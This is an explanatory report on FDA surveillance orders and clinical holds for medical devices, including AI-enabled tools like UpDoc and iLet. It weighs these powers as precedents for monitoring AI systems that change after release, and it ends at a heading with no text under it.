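# FDA Surveillance Orders and Clinical Holds for Medical Devices as a Precedent for Monitoring AI Systems That Change After Release

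## How a medical device gets to market in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell and supervises those devices once they reach patients. Two of its powers deal with risks that nobody can fully judge in advance. A surveillance order, issued under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, requires a manufacturer to study a device already on sale. A clinical hold stops a trial of a device, mainly because the trial puts its subjects at unreasonable risk.

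Surveillance orders and clinical holds are possible precedents for supervising artificial intelligence (AI), because developers often change AI systems after release, and a test of last year's system may reveal little about this year's. The two powers apply at different stages of a device's life, however. The FDA can order surveillance of a device on sale, but a clinical hold can stop only trials.

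### Intended use and risk class

Whether a product is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to be used for. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act's definition covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, as long as they do not work mainly by chemical action, as drugs do. A program for sharpening ordinary photographs becomes a device when a company sells it for sharpening mammograms. The FDA judges intent largely from labels, advertising and the company's other statements.

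The FDA places each type of device in one of three classes according to risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (2016) lists elastic bandages and examination gloves as examples of class I, infusion pumps and powered wheelchairs as class II, and heart valves as class III. All three classes are subject to "general controls", such as registering the factory and following good manufacturing practice. Class II devices may also have to meet "special controls" for their type, such as a performance standard or particular labeling. The FDA considers these controls insufficient for class III devices and normally requires proof that the individual device is safe and effective. About 63% of the devices that manufacturers listed with the FDA in fiscal year 2016 were exempt from review before sale.

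### Three routes to market

Authorization is the umbrella term here for the FDA's permission to market a device. It comes by one of three main routes.

The most common route to market for devices that need FDA review is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer picks a device already on the market, called the "predicate", and shows that its own product is substantially equivalent. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers usually don't need to submit clinical data. How much the comparison shows about the new device depends on the predicate, and the Congressional Research Service points out that the FDA may never have assessed the predicate's own safety and effectiveness.

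Premarket approval is the most demanding route and applies mainly to class III devices. The manufacturer normally runs clinical studies and must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, regardless of how it compares with devices already on the market.

A new type of device has no predicate, so it falls into class III automatically, even if its risks are modest. Through De Novo classification, its manufacturer can ask the FDA to put it in class I or II instead. If the FDA agrees, it usually writes special controls for the new type, and later manufacturers can use that first device as a predicate for their own 510(k)s.

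### Testing an unauthorized device on people

A company that needs clinical data to get a device authorized has to test the device on patients before it is authorized. An investigational device exemption makes this lawful. *Investigational Device Exemptions*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets the rules for these studies and sorts them by risk.

A significant-risk device has the potential to pose a serious risk to a subject's health, safety or welfare. The regulation names implants, devices that support or sustain life, and devices of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease, but it also covers any other device with that potential. The sponsor of a study of such a device must apply to the FDA and may not begin the study until the agency approves the application.

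The rules are lighter for other studies. The sponsor explains to an institutional review board, the ethics committee that oversees research on people, why the device does not pose a significant risk. If the board approves, the regulation treats the study as having an exemption, and the sponsor does not have to apply to the FDA unless the agency asks it to. The sponsor must still obtain informed consent, monitor the study and keep records.

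Some studies are exempt from nearly all of these rules. They include tests of diagnostic devices that are noninvasive, put no energy into the body and are not used for diagnosis without confirmation by another, medically established method. This exemption matters a great deal for AI because much software that reads scans can meet those conditions.

In studies that the rules cover, the sponsor may not promote the device or charge more for it than it costs to make, develop and handle, whether or not the risk is significant. The law therefore distinguishes a trial from a sale, and that distinction determines which powers the FDA can use.

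### One imaging tool from trial to sale

In September 2026, DeepHealth received 510(k) clearance for a tool that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Suppose another company wants to build a similar tool.

The company begins by developing the software on stored X-rays. At this stage there is no trial to put on hold and no product on sale to study. To gather evidence, the company could take the cheaper option of having radiologists read a set of old X-rays with and without the tool and comparing their accuracy. This changes no patient's care, and the company will probably not need to apply to the FDA. A riskier study would run the tool on patients as they arrive and use its results to choose which X-rays no radiologist will review. Nobody would then confirm the tool's negative findings,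 so the exemption for diagnostic devices would not apply, and missing a collapsed lung could clearly cause serious harm. The company would have to apply for an investigational device exemption, and at this stage a clinical hold can stop the work.

The company must then submit its 510(k), even if it has earlier clearances. On 17 September 2026, the FDA issued a final order that keeps the 510(k) requirement for four kinds of radiology AI and rejects a partial exemption sought by the Australian company Harrison.ai (康, 2026, *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*).

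Once the FDA clears the tool, hospitals can buy it. The manufacturer must now send the agency adverse event reports, and the FDA can impose a surveillance order if the tool meets the legal conditions. A clinical hold no longer applies to the tool, so the FDA must use other powers if it wants the tool withdrawn. The stages can overlap. If the manufacturer tests its next version on patients while hospitals use the current one, a hold would stop the test and leave the current version in use.

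Most AI-enabled devices have no clinical trial that the public can see. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI-enabled device that the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Companies may have run studies that they never registered, so the true numbers may be higher. Even so, a power that applies only to trials, such as the clinical hold, will seldom have affected these products.

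### Locked and adaptive models

An AI-enabled device is a medical device that uses a machine-learning model to perform some or all of its function. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. In the X-ray tool, the model computes *y* = *f*(*x*; θ), where *x* is an image, *y* is a score for how likely an abnormality is, and θ is the set of all parameters. To train the model, the developer runs it on X-rays whose correct answers are known, measures the error, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

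The parameters θ of a locked model stay fixed until the manufacturer releases a new version, while those of an adaptive model keep changing during use as the model learns from new data. If an adaptive X-ray tool learned from each hospital's corrections, two hospitals that installed identical copies in January could have different tools by June, and neither would be quite the tool that the FDA reviewed.

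The performance of a product with a locked model can still change. The manufacturer can retrain the model and ship a new version every month. It can also create a new version without changing the model's parameters, for example by changing the score above which the tool raises an alert. Even if the manufacturer changes nothing, the model can become less accurate because the patients or the scanners have changed, a problem known as drift.

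### How many AI-enabled devices there are

The FDA has authorized more than 1,600 AI-enabled devices. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gave that figure in September 2026, and *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026) repeated it in December from a US trade journal.

The number is approximate. The FDA says its own list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not comprehensive; staff find entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications. Outside tallies also differ. Lunde's count is 1,357 for early December 2025, while IntuitionLabs' *FDA's AI Medical Device List* (2025) has 1,451 for the end of that year. New authorizations cannot explain the gap of 94, because a whole quarter brings fewer than that. The list also counts decisions rather than products, so BrightHeart's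 View Classifier, for example, appears twice within a month in 2025. Some entries are complete MRI scanners or ultrasound machines with an AI component.

Nearly all AI-enabled devices authorized recently have reached the market through the 510(k) route. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 authorizations between April and June 2026, of which 84 were 510(k) clearances and two were De Novo grants. In an edition of the FDA's list that runs to 29 September 2025, every entry from March 2025 onward is a 510(k) clearance except for two De Novo grants. Most of these devices are for radiology.

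It is harder to establish whether any authorized device learns continuously in use, because the FDA's list has no column for whether a model is locked or adaptive. In August 2026, the agency was still seeking comments on the complexities of continuous learning in deployed devices, as part of a discussion paper on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content), according to the law firm Katten's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*. That suggests adaptive devices are rare, if any exist.

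### A device that talks to patients

On 25 June 2026, UpDoc (2026), a small California company, announced that the FDA had cleared what the company called the first medical software with patient-facing large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can hold a conversation. The FDA (2025) had sent the clearance letter six months earlier, on 23 December 2025. On the day of the announcement, Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) could not rule out a second, newer clearance, but articles from two law firms, McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* and Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, tie the announcement to the December letter.

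UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. It is a class II device, and the FDA cleared it as a drug dose calculator by comparison with d-Nav, an older insulin program into which patients type their readings. A doctor first sets a plan that specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood glucose and the rule for changing the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, missed doses and symptoms by voice or chat. According to Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. No adjustment may exceed 20% unless the doctor decides otherwise. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. UpDoc is not an adaptive model in the sense above, because the rule for calculating the dose stays the same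 even as the dose changes from week to week.

The company did no clinical testing for the submission. It relied on software and cybersecurity tests and on studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product without making dangerous mistakes. According to Innolitics, the main risk is that the language model will extract the wrong facts or pass them on incorrectly to the part that calculates the dose. If a patient says "80" and the system records "180", the dose will be wrong even if the calculation is done correctly.

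The clearance included a change plan, a set of future modifications the FDA authorizes in advance. The company's summary lists five categories: default settings and clinical definitions, additional insulin products, dosing options, the user interface, and new ways of entering data. (The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* refers to six categories but also lists five.) Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose, and must pass all planned software tests.

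None of the categories mentions replacing or retraining the language model. The closest is data entry, which covers new channels such as voice commands. A change of model therefore appears to fall under the ordinary rule in the FDA's letter, which requires a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness or if it greatly alters the intended use. The company first judges for itself whether a change meets that test, though it would violate the Act if it sold the device without a required submission. Outsiders have little means of checking that judgment. According to press reports in 2024, UpDoc used several companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, but the FDA's public documents on the clearance do not name the language model or its version, as Innolitics noted. A hospital cannot learn from those documents which model its patients are talking to, or whether it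 has changed since the FDA cleared the device.

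## Orders to study a device that is already on sale

The FDA cleared UpDoc based on tests that the company ran before it had customers. Those tests give little idea of how often the software will mishear a glucose reading once patients talk to it at home every day. The FDA could find out under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows it to order a manufacturer to collect data on a device in ordinary use. Congress added the section in 1990 and last amended it in 2012.

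### Which devices qualify

The U.S. Code's *Postmarket surveillance* section applies only to class II and class III devices. The device must also meet at least one of four conditions, or triggers:

- If the device failed, serious harm to someone's health would be reasonably likely.
- The FDA expects significant use of the device in children.
- The manufacturer intends the device to stay in the body for more than a year.
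- The device sustains or supports life, and people use it outside hospitals and similar facilities.

Any one trigger is enough, and none requires proof that the device has already hurt anyone. *Postmarket Surveillance* (2002), Part 822 of the Code of Federal Regulations, puts the section into practice, and its definitions make the triggers wider than they first appear. A "failure" includes any deviation from the device's performance specifications. If a manufacturer specifies that its software catches 90% of collapsed lungs and the rate slips to 80%, the software has failed, even if it never crashed. A life-supporting device can be one that only provides information essential to keeping a vital function going, and a doctor's office counts as outside a facility.

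A device that meets a trigger is only eligible for an order. The FDA issues the order once it has identified a surveillance question, the specific safety or effectiveness issue that the manufacturer must resolve. For the chest X-ray tool, a question might be whether it misses more collapsed lungs on portable scanners than on fixed ones. Health Law Advisor, a law firm's blog, lists the usual sources of such questions, including adverse event reports, recalls, the FDA's review before authorization, other governments and the scientific literature. The agency can first demand information from the manufacturer to help define the question. It then sends a letter that identifies the device and gives the reason for the order.

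The FDA can send that letter when it authorizes the device or any time afterward. But it can make the study a condition of authorization only if the device is expected to have significant use in children. Any other device can go on sale whether or not the company has agreed to a plan.

### Fifty-one months from order to last data

The manufacturer has 30 days from receiving the order to submit a plan. The plan must cover whom or what the study will observe, which outcomes it will measure to answer the surveillance question, the sample size, the sources of data and the statistical tests. The manufacturer must also name a qualified person to run the study. The FDA then has 60 days to decide whether that person is suitable and whether the plan will produce useful data. It can approve the plan, reject it or ask for specific revisions. The agency sets the deadline for a revised plan case by case.

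Surveillance must begin within 15 months of the order, a deadline Congress added in 2012. Submission and review take about three of those months, which leaves roughly a year for revisions, ethics approval and recruitment.

The FDA can then require up to 36 months of prospective surveillance, in which researchers identify the subjects at the start and follow them over time. A longer period requires the manufacturer's agreement or, if they can't agree, a formal dispute process. For devices with significant use in children, however, the FDA can order more than 36 months on its own if it needs the time to assess, for example, how the device affects growth and development.

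The 36 months run from the start of surveillance, not from the order. In the longest ordinary case, the last data therefore come 51 months (15 + 36) after the order, and the final report comes later.

In 51 months, a manufacturer that updates its software every month would release about 50 versions. Under Part 822, the company needs written approval for any change to the study plan that would affect the data, but Part 822 itself has no rule about changing the device during the study. The FDA could shorten the wait considerably by asking a question that existing records can answer, because only prospective studies have to follow patients over time and are subject to the 36-month limit. A hospital that has stored two years of X-rays with the tool's scores and the radiologists' final reports already has most of what a study of existing records needs.

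A manufacturer that fails to get a plan approved, or fails to follow it, commits a prohibited act, and its device becomes legally "misbranded". The government can seize the devices, seek an injunction or civil penalties, or prosecute. Bad results do not trigger these sanctions, so if a study shows that a device is dangerous, the FDA must use its separate powers over products on sale. A company that stops selling the device must still finish the study unless the FDA releases it from that duty.

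A manufacturer that objects to an order can meet the director of the office that issued it, request an internal review or an informal hearing, or take the matter to the Medical Devices Dispute Resolution Panel. Under the U.S. Code, failing to comply with the order while a review under the Act's dispute resolution procedure is pending does not put the device in violation, unless the FDA decides that public health requires otherwise. The manufacturer can also ask for an exemption for one model by showing that the surveillance question does not apply to it or that other data already answer it.

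### Post-approval studies, incident reports and the European rule

The FDA can also require a study as a condition of premarket approval. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared these "post-approval studies" with surveillance orders in *FDA Ordered Postmarket Studies to Better Understand Safety Issues* (2015). The law sets no maximum length for a post-approval study, and since 2008 the FDA has required makers of new leads for implantable defibrillators to follow at least 1,000 patients for five years. But the agency can impose these studies only on devices that go through premarket approval or a special route for rare diseases. Nearly all recently authorized AI-enabled devices came through 510(k) clearance, so a surveillance order is the FDA's main way to require a particular study of them after release.

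Adverse event reporting is a continuing duty that needs no order. The reports can alert the FDA to a problem, but they arrive one incident at a time, and nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. In many cases, nobody knows how many people used the device without trouble either, so ten reports of missed strokes could come from a thousand scans or from a million. Surveillance under section 522 must be "active, systematic, scientifically valid", and one of its stated purposes is to find the actual rate of harms that the manufacturer expected. The FDA is also developing its own system to find unreported problems by analyzing health records, insurance claims and similar data, according to GAO's *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024).

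The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires every manufacturer to run a surveillance system for each device, in proportion to the device's risk, and to gather data on safety and performance throughout the device's lifetime. Monitoring therefore starts when the device is released, without waiting for a regulator to find a reason to act. This matters for problems that produce few complaints, such as a slow loss of accuracy. The American approach has the advantage that the FDA chooses the question and must approve the method, while a European manufacturer designs its own routine surveillance and may not look hard for an answer that would hurt its sales.

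### A stroke tool, a diabetes assistant and a chatbot

Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, one of many stroke-triage tools on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, examines brain scans and alerts a specialist to likely strokes so that those scans are read first. It is a class II device. Because it is used in hospitals, the trigger for life support outside a hospital does not apply, and the case for an order depends on whether a failure would be reasonably likely to cause serious harm. A manufacturer could argue that it would not, because radiologists still read every scan and a patient whose stroke the software misses waits no longer than patients did before the hospital bought it. That argument weakens if staff come to treat the absence of an alert as good news and move the scan down the queue, since delay in treating a stroke can cause permanent disability, which counts as serious harm. The FDA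 would probably have the power to order a study, and a good surveillance question would be how staff respond when there is no alert.

UpDoc is an easier case. It is class II, and a patient who takes far too much insulin can lose consciousness or die. The doctor's plan and the normal limit of 20% on each adjustment reduce the risk, but the software could fail in a way that bypasses those safeguards. UpDoc is for adults, so the trigger for children doesn't apply. The trigger for life support at home might apply, because the software provides information about a dose that some patients need to survive. The FDA doesn't need to decide that if the serious-harm trigger applies.

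The third case is a general chatbot that millions of children use for homework, company and advice, some of it about their health. Heavy use by children is enough for the FDA to order a study of a device, even without a finding of danger. But a general chatbot is not a device unless its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so the FDA cannot order a study of this one. If the company began to advertise it as a treatment for depression in teenagers, the FDA might be able to order a study even if the software stayed the same. It is odd that section 522 does not cover this chatbot but does cover the Snoo Smart Sleeper, a motorized bassinet that far fewer children use and that has been under an order since March 2023.

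### Orders on software

The FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* listed 21 active orders in June 2026. None of the devices under those orders is among the mid-2019 to September 2025 entries on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices. UpDoc was not under an active order either.

This result is limited to active orders, so it would miss an AI-enabled device whose order had already ended. The FDA also updated its AI list on 4 September 2026, according to its *CDRH New* page, and the list has never been comprehensive. Still, there is no clear example of an active order on a listed device among the more than 1,600 authorizations.

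The closest examples are four programs that calculate insulin doses for people with diabetes. The last column of the table gives the date 51 months after each order.

| Software | Manufacturer | Date of order | Status in June 2026 | 51 months after order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartAdjust | Insulet | 21 December 2022 | Delayed | March 2027 |
| Control-IQ | Tandem Diabetes Care | 3 November 2023 | Ongoing | February 2028 |
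| iLet Dosing Decision Software | Beta Bionics | 4 March 2024 | Delayed | June 2028 |
| DEKA Loop | DEKA Research and Development | 1 May 2025 | Ongoing | August 2029 |

The iLet software is particularly relevant because it changes in use. Every five minutes it takes a reading from a glucose sensor and works out how much insulin a pump should deliver. The user enters only a body weight at the start, and the software adjusts itself from there. Its clearance summary (FDA, 2023) describes algorithms that "continually adapt" to each person's needs and "lifelong adaptive learning". The summary calls them control algorithms and does not mention machine learning, which may explain why iLet is missing from the AI list. The software is at least similar to an adaptive model, because two people who start with identical copies will soon have versions that dose them differently. It adapts within fixed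 limits, such as a maximum of three units of insulin at once in response to a sensor reading.

Before clearance, Beta Bionics ran a 13-week randomized trial with 440 participants. The FDA issued its order less than ten months after clearance. The resulting study will follow about 1,875 users aged six and over for a year, according to FindATrial's *Observing the iLet Bionic Pancreas in real-world use for type 1 diabetes*. That is about 1,875 person-years of use, compared with at most 110 in the trial. If a dangerous malfunction occurred once in every 500 person-years, the trial would probably have missed it, while the new study would likely record three or four cases. The new study can measure how often an event happens to iLet users, but it has no comparison group, so researchers will need outside data to tell whether the event is less common among people who use another method.

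WhichTrial's *The iLet Experience Study* gives a start date of May 2024 and an expected finish in June 2027, a year before the 51-month limit, but the FDA marks the study as delayed. Connected software makes some data much easier to collect, but researchers still have to recruit users and keep them in the study.

Control-IQ shows how orders follow a product as it changes. An earlier study under section 522 covered users aged six and over, and Decentrialz's *Control-IQ Observational (CLIO) Post-Approval Study* lists it as completed. The current study covers children aged two to five and specifies version 1.5 of the software, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *PS230005 Control-IQ 1.5 Post-Approval Study*. This approach works when important versions come years apart, but it would be unworkable if each of 50 monthly versions needed its own order and year of follow-up.

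### Hips, mesh, duodenoscopes and Essure

With so few orders on software, the best evidence of how the power works comes from four groups of physical devices.

In metal-on-metal hip implants, a metal ball moves in a metal socket, and particles that wear off can damage bone and tissue. In May 2011 the FDA ordered manufacturers to study these implants. GAO counted 176 orders on orthopedic devices that year. Many of these orders never led to a separate study. In July 2024, Health Law Advisor found many of them listed in the FDA's database as "consolidated", meaning that one study covered several devices, or "terminated". The FDA terminates an order when the manufacturer has not answered the question or cannot do so, or when the question no longer matters. In 2016 the FDA took a separate step and began to require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips, which had reached the market through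 510(k) clearance. After that, manufacturers stopped selling them in the United States.

Surgical mesh followed a similar course. Surgeons implanted it through the vagina to treat pelvic disorders, and some patients suffered severe pain. On the advice of an expert committee, the FDA issued 109 study orders on 3 January 2012. Most manufacturers of mesh for prolapse, in which pelvic organs drop out of position, left the market instead of completing the studies. The FDA moved that use of mesh into class III in 2016, and in April 2019 it told the last two manufacturers to stop selling. Three-year results from the studies that went ahead became public in 2022 and suggested that mesh worked about as well as repair with the patient's own tissue but had complications of its own. The results were useful to surgeons and to women who already had the implants, but they came a decade after the orders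 and three years after sales had ended.

The FDA's orders on duodenoscopes produced more useful results. Doctors pass these flexible tubes through the mouth into the small intestine. Hospitals reuse them, and scopes that remained dirty after cleaning had spread drug-resistant bacteria between patients. In 2015 the FDA ordered the three manufacturers that then supplied the US market to test how well hospitals were cleaning the scopes in practice. The work fell behind, and the agency sent all three companies warning letters in 2018. Interim results in 2019 showed dangerous organisms in up to about 5% of properly collected samples. This rate had not been known before, and it was well above what the FDA had expected. The agency responded before the studies were over by advising hospitals to move to designs with disposable parts.

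The FDA also ordered studies of new duodenoscope models. The database lists three such orders, issued from November 2019 to April 2021, and all three studies were behind schedule as of June 2026.

Essure was a pair of small metal coils that doctors placed in the fallopian tubes as permanent birth control. On 29 February 2016, after thousands of complaints about pain, bleeding and other problems, the FDA ordered the manufacturer, Bayer, to study it. The agency restricted sales in April 2018, and Bayer stopped selling Essure in the United States at the end of that year, long before the study was finished. Interim results later showed more chronic pelvic pain and abnormal bleeding among women with Essure than among women who had had surgery to close their tubes. Fifty-one months from the order would have ended in May 2020, but the FDA extended the follow-up, and the study was still running in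 June 2026, more than ten years after the order. The results came too late to inform the decision about whether to keep selling Essure, but they can still help women who have the coils.

### How many studies reach an answer

GAO counted 392 surveillance orders that FDA issued between May 2008 and February 2015. By the end of that period, eight studies were complete, 40 were ongoing and 344, or 88%, were inactive. Manufacturers had merged 108 of the inactive studies into combined studies. The remaining 236 were inactive for other reasons, such as the device no longer being sold.

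The 2% completion rate is low partly because orders were combined and GAO counted early. Combining orders makes sense when a company sells ten similar hips, and it lowers the number of completed studies without losing much information. When GAO counted, the hip orders of May 2011 would not reach 51 months until August 2015, and the mesh orders would not until April 2016. The delays are harder to excuse, since slightly fewer than half of the 40 ongoing studies were behind schedule, and those had been running for about four years on average.

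More recent figures show little sign that timing has improved. In June 2026, the FDA marked 12 of the 21 active orders as delayed. Twelve orders, not all of them the same ones, were more than 51 months old, including two from 2011 on artificial jaw joints. Some of these manufacturers may have agreed to longer studies, and a list of active orders overrepresents slow studies because prompt ones drop off it. Even so, several generations of a device can be released before a study produces an answer.

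Orders have also become much rarer. Health Law Advisor found that they peaked in 2011 and 2012, that surprisingly few studies had been completed, and that the program had more recently "fallen into disuse". The database lacked the information needed to work out how long the studies took or how many patients they enrolled. The writer also doubted whether the FDA got much value from the results. He is a lawyer who advises device companies, but the missing data make his view hard to disprove.

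The main practical obstacle is recruitment. Patients can already get the device from their doctor, so they have little reason to join a study, and doctors get little from taking part besides paperwork. FDA officials told GAO that they suggest remedies such as hiring a dedicated recruiter. Weak supervision has also been an obstacle. The National Academies' *Safe Medical Devices for Children* (2006) reported that the FDA recognized it had done poorly at tracking the studies it required. The agency now runs an automated tracking system and updates its public database every Sunday, according to FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Program* page, so the public can at least see which studies are late.

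It is harder to see what happens to a company that ignores an order. In April 2026 the FDA marked one active order, for Empower Medical Devices' tool for removing breast implants, as "noncompliant". By June the order had disappeared from the active list, which could mean that the company complied, that the FDA released it from the order, or that the product was no longer on the market.

Post-approval studies have a better record, though not a good one. GAO found that manufacturers had completed 62 of 313, or 20%, and that most of the ongoing ones were on schedule. The FDA has more leverage over these studies because it can settle their design while the company is still waiting for approval. But another study, of high-risk devices approved in 2010 and 2011, found that three to five years after approval, companies had finished only about 13% of the studies they had begun (Medical Xpress, 2015).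 Finished studies do not necessarily lead to significant FDA action either. Fox News reported on Pew Charitable Trusts research that examined more than 223 required studies of 158 devices, ordered from 2005 to 2011. Only one led the FDA to do anything beyond changing a label. A label change can be the right response to a small risk, so this figure alone does not show that the studies failed, but it does suggest that they rarely lead the FDA to remove a device from sale.

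### Orders that work before the study ends

Completion rates may be the wrong test of surveillance orders. A manufacturer that doubts its product, or earns little from it, may prefer to stop selling it rather than pay for a study. Patients are then protected from that product years before any study could have produced results. On this view, many of the 236 inactive orders that were not consolidated could be successes. Prolapse mesh is the best example, since most of its manufacturers left the market after the orders arrived and the FDA had to remove only two.

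This has some merit, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. GAO did not report how many orders became inactive because the product had left the market, and it also listed other causes, such as a change in the device's approved use or a company answering the question from published data. Mesh makers also faced thousands of lawsuits and the prospect of a much stricter review during the same years, so nobody can say how many would have stayed on the market if they had faced only the order.

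When companies can withdraw a device instead of studying it, which devices stay on sale also depends on profit, which is a poor guide to safety. A large company can afford to study a dangerous device that sells well and keep it on the market, while a small company may withdraw a safe device because it sells poorly. The surveillance question then goes unanswered, so competitors with similar products can't learn from the findings. This is especially bad for implants, because patients still have them in their bodies after the withdrawal.

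Unlike the maker of an implant, the manufacturer of an AI-enabled device can switch it off everywhere in a day and leave nothing in anyone's body. It can also replace the version under study with a new one and tell the FDA that the old version is no longer on sale. Part 822 allows a company to request release from the study on that ground, and the FDA decides each request individually. If the agency agreed too readily, a manufacturer could escape every study by updating its product, but a refusal would require the company to keep studying software that no patient uses.

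## Stopping a trial and stopping a product on sale

If a surveillance study shows that a device is dangerous, the FDA must use a separate power to stop its use. The agency can stop a trial on the basis of one finding, without a hearing. It usually needs stronger evidence to stop a product on sale, and in practice it nearly always relies on the manufacturer to act.

### The clinical hold

Section 520(g)(8) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the Secretary of Health and Human Services, acting through the FDA, to impose a clinical hold. The Secretary may at any time "prohibit the sponsor of an investigation from conducting the investigation". The sponsor is the company, hospital or person that initiated the trial. Congress added the rules on clinical holds in July 2012, according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

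To stop a trial, the FDA must determine that the device represents "an unreasonable risk to the safety of the persons who are the subjects". It must consider the investigators' qualifications, information about the device, the design of the trial, the condition under study and the subjects' health. The law sets no numerical limit on risk, so the FDA has to judge each trial individually.

The same software could present an unreasonable risk in one trial but not in another. In the trial where the chest X-ray tool chooses which images no radiologist will review, the FDA would want to know whether the trial's doctors can recognize a collapsed lung without a radiologist's report, how often the tool missed one on stored images, and whether anyone checks the unread images later. A missed collapsed lung is more urgent than a missed slow-growing nodule, and a delay is more dangerous for a patient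 in intensive care than for an outpatient.

The FDA can add grounds for a hold by regulation. Its rules for device trials contained no added grounds in the July 2026 edition of the eCFR, so unreasonable risk to the subjects appears to be the only ground for now.

The FDA must confirm a clinical hold in writing and specify the information behind it. The word "confirm" suggests that the agency can impose a hold by telephone and send the letter afterward, and the law sets no deadline for the letter. To get the hold lifted, the sponsor sends a written request with enough information to support it. The FDA must answer in writing, with reasons, within 30 days of receiving it.

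A hold has no maximum length, and it does not end automatically if the FDA answers late. By contrast, the law treats an application to begin a trial as approved if the FDA does not refuse it within 30 days.

Under FDA guidance (2014), a sponsor may not enroll anyone else during a hold, but existing subjects should still receive the monitoring and treatment that their safety requires. For instance, if experimental software calculates a person's insulin doses, that person needs another safe way to calculate them before the company switches the software off.

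A hold applies to the trial, not to one version of the device, so the sponsor can't escape it by releasing an update. This matters for software, which may change during a trial. The FDA's rules let the sponsor make a change without advance approval if the change responds to information gathered during the trial and does not significantly alter the device's design or basic principles of operation. The sponsor must notify the FDA within five working days of making the change.

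Sponsors must also stop trials themselves in some cases. A sponsor that learns of an unexpected serious harm must evaluate it immediately. If it decides that the harm presents an unreasonable risk to subjects, it must end the affected parts of the trial within five working days of that decision and within 15 working days of first hearing about the harm. For a significant-risk device, it needs approval from both the FDA and the ethics board to resume. A conscientious sponsor may therefore stop before the FDA considers a hold, but a sponsor that persuades itself that the risk is acceptable has no duty to stop under this rule.

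### Refusals, withdrawals and suspensions

The FDA has much broader grounds for refusing to let a trial begin than for imposing a hold. Its guidance *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations* (2017) lists these grounds, which include inadequate informed consent, poor science, false statements, and risks not outweighed by the expected benefits to subjects and the value of the knowledge. The FDA can also refuse if the sponsor has not supplied enough data to show that testing on people is reasonable. For a hold, it must find the risk unreasonable, although a lack of data may help support that finding.

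Since 2012, the FDA has not been allowed to refuse a trial just because the results might not be good enough to get the device authorized. It can approve a trial on condition that the sponsor resolves certain issues within 45 days, or it can limit the first stage to a small number of subjects. If the sponsor ignores the conditions or its answers raise new safety concerns, the FDA may impose a hold.

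Reuters reported in March 2023 that the FDA had rejected the first application for a human trial from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, in early 2022. Current and former employees described concerns about the implant's lithium battery, whether its fine wires might move within the brain, and whether surgeons could remove it without damaging tissue. Nobody had yet received the implant in a trial, so there was no trial to put on hold. Neuralink had to address the concerns before it could start one, and in May 2023 it announced that the FDA had given permission. If the same concerns had first arisen after several operations, a hold could have prevented more operations while doctors continued to care for the existing subjects.

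Withdrawing an exemption is more final than a hold. The FDA can withdraw one for any reason that would justify a refusal, but it must normally offer the sponsor a hearing first. It can act before the hearing only if continued testing would put public health at unreasonable risk. Sponsors can challenge both refusals and withdrawals in a federal appeals court within 30 days. The list of decisions that qualify for this review, in the section after *Banned devices* in the U.S. Code, does not include holds, though a sponsor might still be able to challenge a hold under general administrative law.

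An ethics board can suspend its approval of a study that breaks the board's requirements or is associated with unexpected serious harm. It doesn't need the FDA's agreement, but it must report the suspension to the agency. The suspension covers only the research that the board oversees. If ten hospitals each use their own board and one board suspends its approval, the trial can continue at the other nine, while an FDA hold can stop it at all ten.

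The term "clinical hold" is more familiar from drug trials, where it has a broader meaning. A company can usually begin a drug trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application unless the agency imposes a hold. A drug hold can therefore prevent a trial from starting, as a refusal does for a device. The drug rules also let the FDA impose a partial hold, for example on the highest dose only, but the device statute does not mention partial holds.

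There is no public count of the FDA's device holds, and well-documented examples are hard to find. The main reason is that the agency's rules bar it from disclosing that an investigational device exemption exists until it grants the device premarket approval, unless the exemption is already public knowledge. Most AI-enabled devices go through 510(k) clearance instead and never receive premarket approval. The hold is therefore a precedent in law more than in practice, since outsiders cannot check whether the FDA uses it, or whether it does so promptly and fairly.

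### Why a hold cannot stop sales

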